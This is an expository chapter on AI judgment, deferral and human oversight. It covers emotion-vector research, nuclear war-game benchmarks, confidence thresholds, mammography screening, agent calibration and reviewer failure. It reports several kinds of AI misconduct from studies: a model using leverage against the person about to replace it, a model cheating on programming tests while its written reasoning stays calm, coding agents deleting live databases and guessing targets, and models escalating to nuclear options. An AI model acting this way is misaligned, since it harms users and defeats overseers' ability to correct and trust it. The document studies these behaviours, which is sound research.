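For people, a delay can provide time to think, new information or a chance to cool off. Longer reasoning gives a model only time to think. A model that writes 50,000 tokens about a brain scan has no more facts about the patient than it had at the start. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to "xhigh" reasoning multiplied the price of each answer by nearly a hundred, but only raised its score from about two right answers in 85 to nine. The paper concludes that the models were failing to get the right evidence out of the picture, and that writing more text did not help them do so.

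A model can get new information by using tools, for example to search a database, order another test or ask a person. It could also wait for tomorrow's results. These delays can have option value, but reasoning longer about an unchanged file has none. A hospital that wants a model to be careful about ending treatment should therefore check what the model looked up as well as how long it reasoned.

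A separate question is whether a model has anything like an emotion that could subside during a delay. The best evidence comes from a study of a model's internal activity.

### How Anthropic found emotion concepts in a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their employer, Anthropic, makes. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that emotion. Then they ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. For each emotion they calculated

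emotion vector = average activations in its stories − average activations across all emotions

The resulting pattern distinguishes, for example, stories about desperation from other stories. The researchers also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes interfered with the measurement.

A vector found this way might respond only to emotional words, so the researchers tested it on messages that differed in a single number. In one example, a user says he feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, though the message was just as cheerful, so the model was evidently responding to the danger.

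The more important experiments used steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations while it works to strengthen a pattern, or subtract it to weaken the pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues first asked the model to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, and turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered the model as it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, the model would choose an activity over a previously equal rival about 77 per cent of the time after a 212-point rise, and 15 per cent of the time after a 303-point fall.

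The researchers also tested the model for misconduct. In one set of tests, it played an assistant that a fictional company was about to replace, and it had the means to put improper pressure on the person responsible. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a misconduct rate of 22 per cent without steering. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report a rate of 72 per cent with more desperation and less calm, and zero with less desperation and more calm. The tests used an early version of the model, and Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves this way.

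Two further results resemble findings about people. Weakening the "nervous" vector increased misconduct, just as patients with damage to emotional regions of the brain took more risks in the card and coin games. Moderate anger made the model more likely to use its leverage, but strong anger led it to reveal the secret to the whole company, which destroyed the leverage.

In another set of tests, the model faced programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure and peaked as the model considered cheating. Strengthening that vector increased cheating, sometimes while the written reasoning remained calm and methodical. A reviewer who reads a model's reasoning to learn why it made a decision could therefore miss this influence.

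### Why this is not evidence of feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour as an emotion might. They make no claim about whether the model experiences anything, and their methods could not have shown whether it does. A model that learns to predict human writing needs some way to represent desperation, whether or not it feels anything, because desperate characters act differently from calm ones. The same method could also find vectors for hunger or soreness, which few people would take as evidence that a model feels either.

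The vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, not only the assistant's, so they may follow a user's fear in one sentence and the assistant's concern in the next. The researchers found no lasting internal state that corresponds to a mood.

Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, think even the word "functional" is too strong. They argue that human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, whereas the vectors only change what the model writes. They also point out that brain studies have not found one consistent pattern for each human emotion, so a consistent vector seems to them more like a concept of fear than fear itself.

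Their second point is weaker than it looks, because averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories vary, so the method could not have revealed the variety they expect. Their point about attention and speed is better, but they argue it from how models are built and cite no test. Someone could test it by strengthening the "afraid" vector and measuring how many tokens the model writes before it answers and how much of the available evidence it uses. If frightened people decide faster on less evidence and the steered model did the same, the comparison with human fear would be much stronger.

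For decisions, the vectors' effect on choices matters more than what we call them. Steering works like an incidental emotion, because the added desperation has nothing to do with the case. The desperation that builds up over failed attempts is closer to an integral emotion, because the task itself produces it. A person in that state might recover overnight, but a model's earlier failures stay in the text it reads, and each new attempt may add another. Giving it more time on the same task could therefore make matters worse, while starting again without the record of those failures might help it as a night's sleep helps a person. Nobody seems to have tested this.

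### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the best-known study of language models under deadlines, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play a war game as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Both sides moved at once, and whichever escalated further gained territory. A large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than intended.

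No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when losing badly. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win, though in eleven of them one side won by building up a large enough lead. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. If its six wins had been spread at random over these twelve games, there would have been about a 3 per cent chance of all six falling in games with deadlines, so chance is not a very good explanation. Its average action also rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one on Payne's scale, where 100 is all-out conventional war and 450 is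 a limited nuclear strike. The averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed.

The deadline limited the number of turns but left the models just as much time to think on each one. In chess and medicine, a deadline can lead people to consider less, whereas here it removed the value of waiting. A player with many turns left can hold back now and still attack later, but on the last turn it can't. GPT-5.2 wrote in one game that "there is no future turn to recover". The game also ended there, and the winner never had to govern a country after a nuclear war, so a player who cared only about the result had good reason to gamble.

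The deadline games also used different scenarios from the open-ended games. In one, both leaders read that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they read that defeat meant the end of the regime and that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline. That comparison would be fairer, but he doesn't give the number of games, and his list of open-ended scenarios doesn't include this one.

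Payne suggests that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this restraint. His explanation is consistent with the games, but he had no access to OpenAI's training data. GPT-5.2 also still showed some restraint. Three games reached full strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two, accidents raised GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to the top of the scale.

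### What the 95 per cent counts

In one place, Payne gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert. In another, he gives it as the share with "tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached 450 or higher on his scale. People often quote the study as showing that the models used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time.

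Each count is 20 games out of 21. The exception in the second must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, because neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. The category above 450 also includes two threats, to destroy cities and to launch a final strike, so a model could reach it without using a weapon on that turn. Claude reached 450 in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

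The share of individual choices at 450 or above is far lower. Payne counts 28 that came before the end of a game. Even if both sides had made such a choice on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of about 650, or 11 per cent. If each of the roughly 31 choices in an average game had an independent 5 per cent chance of reaching 450, about 80 per cent of games would reach it at least once. The share of games is still alarming, since one nuclear strike is enough, but it does not measure how a model answers a single question.

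### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

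The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of these answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, but chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

This is much more reassuring than Payne's result, probably largely because the studies were designed differently. In the benchmark, no model was losing a game, no rival had just escalated, and holding back did not forfeit territory. But the options did not include asking for more information, consulting an ally or making a conditional offer, any of which a careful person might do first. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers.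 In most of those 12, they combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

The benchmark's most useful finding may be that models answer inconsistently. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call this noise, and it undermines one of the main arguments for machines, that they treat the same facts in the same way. The researchers ran the models with some randomness in the choice of each token. A developer can reduce this randomness, but the model would then give one of its answers every time, and that answer might be wrong.

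Details that should perhaps matter less also changed the answers. On average, 31 per cent of choices were nuclear when the model advised North Korea, and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear choices by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues also cite work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

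### The missing comparison with people

Neither study included people, so neither shows whether the models were more reckless than human leaders would have been. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, in a war game about the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the national security experts who played. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive, and both report that the responses changed with the details of the scenario. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

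Payne's models are ageing too. His 21 games were enough to show that a model can behave very differently when the end of a game is near, but not to estimate how often a current model would. Nobody's life depended on the outcome, and a model may treat a crisis between two invented states as a story in which leaders are expected to be dramatic, especially when the instructions describe one of them as unpredictable and fond of bravado. Human players also know that a war game is a game, and may be bolder in it than they would be in office.

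Researchers therefore need to put experienced people and current models through the same scenarios under the same deadlines. They should vary the number of turns separately from the time or reasoning allowed per turn, since Payne changed only the number of turns and most human studies change only the time per turn. The scenarios should let players ask for more intelligence and allow a compromise to succeed. Each scenario would need many human teams and many runs of each model, because a model that gives inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions can look cautious or reckless in any single game.

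## Can a machine tell which cases to pass on?

In the nuclear benchmark, language models gave the same answer all five times on fewer than half of the escalation questions. A designer could use that inconsistency by asking a model the same question five times and passing the case to a person whenever the answers differ. The method would miss every case in which the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Any system that picks its own cases for review has this weakness, which matters more when the system makes many confident mistakes.

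### Error and coverage

Engineers judge deferral by comparing the share of cases a machine keeps, called its coverage, with its error rate on those cases. Suppose a program decides 10,000 cases and gets 300 wrong. It then passes on the 1,000 cases it is least certain about, and these include 200 of the mistakes. It keeps 9,000 cases with 100 mistakes, so its error rate falls from 3 to 1.1 per cent. With invented figures for higher thresholds, the results might look like this:

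| Cases passed on | Cases kept | Mistakes among those kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 70 | 0.9% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 0.8% |

Passing on 1,000 cases at random would have caught only about 30 mistakes and left the error rate at 3 per cent, so the program's confidence does help identify mistakes. But the program was confident in the other 100 mistakes, so nobody reviews them. Passing on 4,000 more cases would catch only 60 of these. If the decisions are irreversible, a later review can't undo the harm from the remaining 40.

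The first 1,000 cases also include 800 that the program would have decided correctly. If reviewers get 10 per cent of the 1,000 wrong, they add 100 mistakes and the total is 200 instead of 300. If they get 20 per cent wrong, the handover gains nothing. (The next section looks at how well reviewers do.)

A machine can also have a low error rate because it decides very few cases. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested a program that assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 patterns of care. It was right in only 34.8 per cent of stays. Among the 8 per cent of stays with a confidence score above 0.6, it was right in 86.4 per cent, and among the 0.9 per cent with a score above 0.95, it was right in 98.6 per cent. The score was a very good guide to which assignments were right, but with a threshold of 0.95, staff would have had to assign more than 99 per cent of the stays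 themselves.

### When passing on uncertain cases helps

Raising the confidence threshold does not always make the remaining decisions more accurate. Suppose a designer raises it from t₁ to t₂, and let w be the share of the kept cases that the machine still keeps. Then

accuracy above t₁ = w × accuracy above t₂ + (1 − w) × accuracy between t₁ and t₂

The first figure is an average of the other two, so accuracy rises only if the machine did worse on the cases it passes on than on the cases it keeps. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time when its confidence is between 70 and 80 per cent, but only 90 per cent of the time when its confidence is higher. Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 per cent then lowers its accuracy, because it passes on the cases it gets right most often. Doku calls such a band an inversion zone and proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only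 if there are no such zones.

Doku admits that the theorem requires little more than that accuracy rise with confidence. In practice, a hospital can use it as a test before relying on a threshold, by sorting past cases into bands of confidence and checking that accuracy rises from each band to the next. The theorem covers only the cases the machine keeps, so it can't show whether people will do better with the cases it passes on.

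Doku's more useful finding is that the benefit of leaving out uncertain predictions depends on why they are uncertain. He trained a program to predict how people would rate films, and measured its confidence by how many past ratings it had to go on. For people new to the program, leaving out the quarter of predictions with the least data reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When the program used early ratings to predict later ones, leaving out the 10 per cent with the least data reduced the error only slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021. Leaving out 25 per cent raised it to 1.035, which was worse than making every prediction. Even a long record of past ratings doesn't show whether someone's taste has changed.

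These differences are small, and a wrong guess about a film harms no one, but the same thing could happen in a hospital. A program with thousands of records of a disease would still have plenty of data about it after a new treatment had changed patients' prospects, so it would confidently predict deaths that no longer happen. Disagreement between programs may be a better signal of which cases to pass on. When Doku trained five versions of the film program and left out the predictions on which they disagreed most, the error on later ratings fell from 1.024 to 1.001. However, five programs trained on the same old records may all give the same outdated answer.

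Some designers instead train a second program to recognise exceptional cases. Doku tried this too, treating the film predictions with the largest errors as the exceptions. He measured how often the second program ranked a true exception above an ordinary case; guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The program did so about 71 per cent of the time on the original data but only 61 to 62 per cent of the time on new users, new films or later ratings. Large errors had also become about three times as common.

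Rare disasters are harder still, because designers have too few past cases to check the confidence score. Even in the hospital data, only about 90 stays passed the strictest threshold, with about one mistake among them. With so few cases, the true error rate could be anywhere between almost zero and about 6 per cent. If a system has made no mistakes in n independent cases, the usual upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. A designer would therefore need about 300,000 cases without a mistake to show that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000. There have been no cases of answering a nuclear attack, so a confidence score of 99.999 per cent for a launch warning would depend almost entirely on the designers' assumptions.

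### Breast cancer screening

Much of the evidence from medicine comes from mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published CoDoC, an early deferral system for medical images. It used past cases to estimate whether a diagnostic program or the doctors had been right more often in each range of the program's scores. It then passed cases to the doctors when the score fell in a range where they had done better. On British mammograms it produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and reduced the doctors' work by 66 per cent. But the test used stored records, so no patient's treatment depended on the result.

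The Swedish MASAI trial tested a similar idea on women attending screening. Normally two radiologists read every scan. For half of the women, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for them to check.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors find before the next screening or within two years. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the number of cancers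 found at screening.

| | With AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group needed 44 per cent less reading work and had 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it did. The rise in cancers found is better established, although *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that it narrowly missed statistical significance in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, with 6.1 cancers found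 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without.

This is strong evidence that a risk score can safely save radiologists' time, but weaker evidence about whether the program picked the right scans for a second reader. No scan in the AI group had more readers than it would have had otherwise, and most had fewer, so extra readings can't explain the extra cancers found. The radiologists probably found them because the program marked suspicious areas, or because they looked harder at scans with high scores. A trial that used the scores only to assign readers, without marking anything, would separate these effects.

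The extra detections may also be worth less than they seem. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have been found in the following two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and some might never have. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That reasoning is sound, but a two-year follow-up can't confirm the benefit.

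Mammograms also show how common confident misses are. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the program used in MASAI with a newer one on past scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers found by screening and 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. The newer version gave it to 93.5 per cent and 44.5 per cent, so it had improved on the cancers that radiologists already found but not on those they missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Some of these may not have been visible on the scan, in which case assigning readers differently would not have caught them.

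In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan and so had a chance to notice a confident mistake by the program. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a hospital let the program decide easy cases alone.

### Confidence during a long task

A language model agent makes many decisions in a row, and its estimate of success can change after each one. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, had up to 50 steps to do chores in a simulated household. Qwen completed 51 per cent of its runs and Llama 32 per cent.

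Both models became more overconfident as the runs went on. In the first ten steps, Qwen's estimates were 12 percentage points too low on average, and in the last ten they were 42 points too high. Llama's went from 30 points too high to 83. Successful runs tend to finish early, so those that reach the last ten steps are mostly going badly, but the models did not lower their estimates nearly enough.

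The stronger of two models was worse calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 72 per cent of 300 questions that required looking up facts right, compared with 66 per cent for the older Qwen2.5-32B. But Gemini was overconfident at every step, by about 25 points at the start, and its overall calibration error was about twice Qwen's.

For deferral, the order of the estimates matters more than their average level, because a designer can correct estimates that are always 20 points too high. In the household runs, Qwen's estimate was higher at a step in a successful run than at a step in a failed one only 53 per cent of the time. For Llama the figure was 29 per cent, so it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Counting the steps so far gave the correct order more than 75 per cent of the time for both models. Lin and colleagues then corrected Llama's estimates statistically. This reduced the calibration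 error almost to zero, but only by making the estimates nearly the same for every run, which left them useless for choosing which runs to stop.

On short question tasks, by contrast, Gemini's stated confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than the step count did. A company can't assume that either signal will work for its own agents, so it should test both on completed tasks.

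A warning also has to come early enough to act on. In runs with a mistake, Qwen made the first one about a third of the way through on average, and Llama about a fifth. At that step, Qwen's confidence that the action was right was 86 per cent and Llama's was 84 per cent, so a rule that stopped the agent below 80 per cent would have let a typical first mistake through. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but it completed the task in one in ten or fewer because undoing the damage had used up too many steps.

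The chance of failure alone is therefore a poor guide to when to step in. Suppose two agents each have a 40 per cent chance of failure. One is about to delete some files, but it is unclear which folder the user meant. The other has already deleted the wrong files. Asking the user a question could save the first task but would do little for the second. A deferral rule based only on the chance of failure would treat them alike. These experiments show that a check before each irreversible step is safer than an alarm triggered by a fall in the agent's confidence. They used chores and quiz questions, and Gemini did only the short tasks, so they can't show how often current agents make irreversible mistakes with high confidence.

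### Training that rewards guessing

The way developers train and test models can make the models' confidence less useful. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most tests encourage guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If a wrong answer instead lost 3 points, an answer with probability p of being right would score p − 3(1 − p) on average, so under Chow's rule the model should answer only when p is above 75 per cent.

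Training on people's ratings of answers can have a similar effect. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before this stage of training and much less so afterwards. Perhaps raters prefer answers that sound sure. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method for training an agent to stop at the right time, which gives it credit for stopping on tasks it would have failed and penalises it for stopping on tasks it would have completed. This addresses the incentive directly, but developers can apply it only to tasks with a known outcome.

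### Asking or assuming

Coding agents are a good test of whether a model asks for help when it should, because users often leave out details. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests how well coding models ask questions, gives an example in which a user asks a model to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting the list and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about other things first and took three turns to reach the right question. The older CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID without asking.

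One way to get a model to ask questions is to set an explicit threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and requires it to ask the user for clarification if the rating reaches a set level. This separates doubt about what the user wants from doubt about how to do it, which the user may be unable to resolve. But the model produces the rating itself, so the rule fails if the model doesn't detect that something is missing.

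Edwards and Schuster's 2026 method, Ask-or-Assume, also uses a coding agent's uncertainty to decide whether the agent should ask a question or proceed on an assumption. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that Ask-or-Assume often missed necessary questions. Its researchers have a reason to stress this weakness because they propose a rival method, which did better with all four models tested when each could ask up to five questions. But their criticism fits the household experiments, where the agents were confident when they made their first mistakes.

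*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on irreversible actions. The researchers gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, on simulated software systems. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it described the action and its target. Half of the versions placed the task where a mistake would stay contained, and half placed it on a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. The agents could act without asking permission.

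The danger hardly affected whether the agents went ahead. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0 per cent when it would be irreversible. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9 per cent of their actions were right and went no further than necessary. When it was vaguest, only 8.6 per cent were, and the agents usually picked a plausible target, such as one of several old branches of a program, and deleted it.

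Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the software around it, but DeepSeek-v4 did so in less than 2 per cent. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's coding program as in another company's, perhaps because OpenAI's has a built-in way to ask. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but danger made little difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a specific fact to ask for, whereas danger doesn't.

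Most of these models were small, and larger ones may be more careful. The wording of the instruction was also the only sign of danger, and the experiment compared just two levels of danger. But it held everything else constant, and the effect was close to zero for all five combinations of model and software. This gives people little reason to assume that these agents will slow down before an irreversible act.

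### How often agents stop in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. New users interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Yet experienced users let it work without approving each action in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for newer users.

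Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users usually interrupt after the agent has started to act. This works well if the agent has made a bad edit that the user can reverse, but much less well if it has already sent an email. Users also interrupted for many reasons other than mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32 per cent), and in 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

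When Claude Code stopped, it was offering the user a choice of approaches in 35 per cent of cases, clarifying a vague request in 13 per cent, and seeking approval before an action in only 11 per cent. Anthropic accepts that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures also leave out the questions it should have asked but didn't, which nobody can count without knowing what users wanted.

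### Triggers based on irreversibility

A designer can avoid relying on a machine's confidence by requiring a person's approval for certain actions, however confident the machine is. In 2026 a coding agent working on a test version of PocketOS's software deleted the company's live database and its backups, disrupting car rental businesses that depended on the company. A confidence threshold might not have stopped the deletion, because an agent that believes it is working on a test system may be highly confident that deleting data is safe. A rule that prevented agents from deleting any database without a person's approval would have stopped it.

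Such a rule needs few requests if irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 80 of them irreversible, and gets 3 per cent of both kinds wrong. As in the earlier example, deferring the least certain tenth catches two thirds of its mistakes. This leaves 72 irreversible actions unchecked, with an average of 0.8 mistakes among them. Checking those 72 as well takes about 90 reviews for each extra mistake caught, assuming the reviewers miss nothing. The extra reviews are worthwhile if the harm from a mistake is more than 90 times the burden of a review, as it surely is when a company loses its database.

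Of the terms in the deferral threshold, the confidence trigger depends on p, the machine's chance of error, and the irreversibility trigger depends on L, the loss from a mistake. Engineers can often judge L in advance from the type of action, without an estimate from the machine. They can also enforce the irreversibility trigger outside the model. Ji and colleagues propose having the operating system block dangerous commands until someone approves them, so the rule holds even if the agent misjudges the situation.

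Someone still has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and this is sometimes hard. Claude produced the 0.8 per cent figure by classifying single actions without seeing the rest of the task, so it may leave out actions that did harm only in combination. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, agents most often went too far when changing settings that many parts of a system share. They did so in 60 per cent of runs that involved live traffic and 77 per cent of those that involved infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14 to 38 per cent elsewhere. A change to a setting can look easy to reverse, but the customers it cuts off may not come back. Anthropic's figure also comes from a service where software engineering accounts for nearly half of all use, so it may be much too low for agents in hospitals or banks.

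The trigger is also of little help where every case is irreversible. A rule that sends every execution to a person does not help that person decide which files need the most attention. The trigger works better when only one option is final, such as withdrawing treatment, because the program can still choose the other by itself. For a missile warning, where holding fire may be irreversible too, the trigger would send every alarm to an officer.

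Designers can use both triggers by having the machine ask a person to approve every irreversible action, as well as any other action it isn't confident about. But each added rule means more requests. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the actions may well have been fine, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. But a user who approved everything without reading would give the same answer 93 per cent of the time, and nobody would notice the difference until the agent asked to do something disastrous.

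## Does the person who receives the case decide well?

Human review can fail in ways other than careless approval. Whether a handover helps depends on e, the reviewer's chance of error, which most designers assume is small. Psychologists began to doubt this assumption more than forty years ago, when people in factories and aircraft first had to watch machines and step in when something went wrong.

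### Skills that fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines plants where automatic controls run the process and an operator takes over in emergencies. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that they can't work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest, and operators now get little practice at them. After months of watching, an experienced operator who could once bring the process to a new level smoothly may overcorrect and make it swing back and forth. The operator then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a misjudgment.

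Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, he has no good way to check its decisions.

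Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of fading skill at four Polish centres that had introduced a program to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When working without the program, doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the fall.

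Bainbridge's argument applies less directly to a judge who receives the five hardest files out of forty, because he still practises on hard files every day. But he no longer sees ordinary ones, and may gradually lose his sense of what they look like.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argues that a person in this position may be there mainly to take the blame. She compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the system's reputation by taking the blame.

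One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had known about the clogged filters that started it, and the control room's designers had left the operators to infer the water level.

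She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and Uber's own system sounded an alarm only a fraction of a second before the impact. The driver had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver had some control, since she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

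Elish's argument is a problem for people who want a human to decide so that someone is responsible. A reviewer who has no time to study a file can do little to improve the decision, but can still be punished for it.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, surveyed 41 policies in 2022 that require people to oversee such algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty program by pointing to the official who checks it. If he is right, requiring a reviewer may lead a court to allow a sentencing program it would otherwise have rejected. This is the sceptics' best argument, because it explains how oversight could be worse than no oversight. But it depends on reviewers being poor at the job, and the experimental evidence on that is more mixed than Green suggests.

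### When a person and a machine decide together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

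| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions only | −0.27 |
| The same, where people were better than the machine | +0.46 |
| The same, where the machine was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with a machine's help than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them would have done alone. One set of experiments in the review used the same layout for each task and a machine that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the machine's help, so they would have done better by always following it. With photographs of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good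 at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

As machines improve, more tasks will presumably resemble the hotel reviews. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should take part in such cases at all if there is no ethical or legal reason to.

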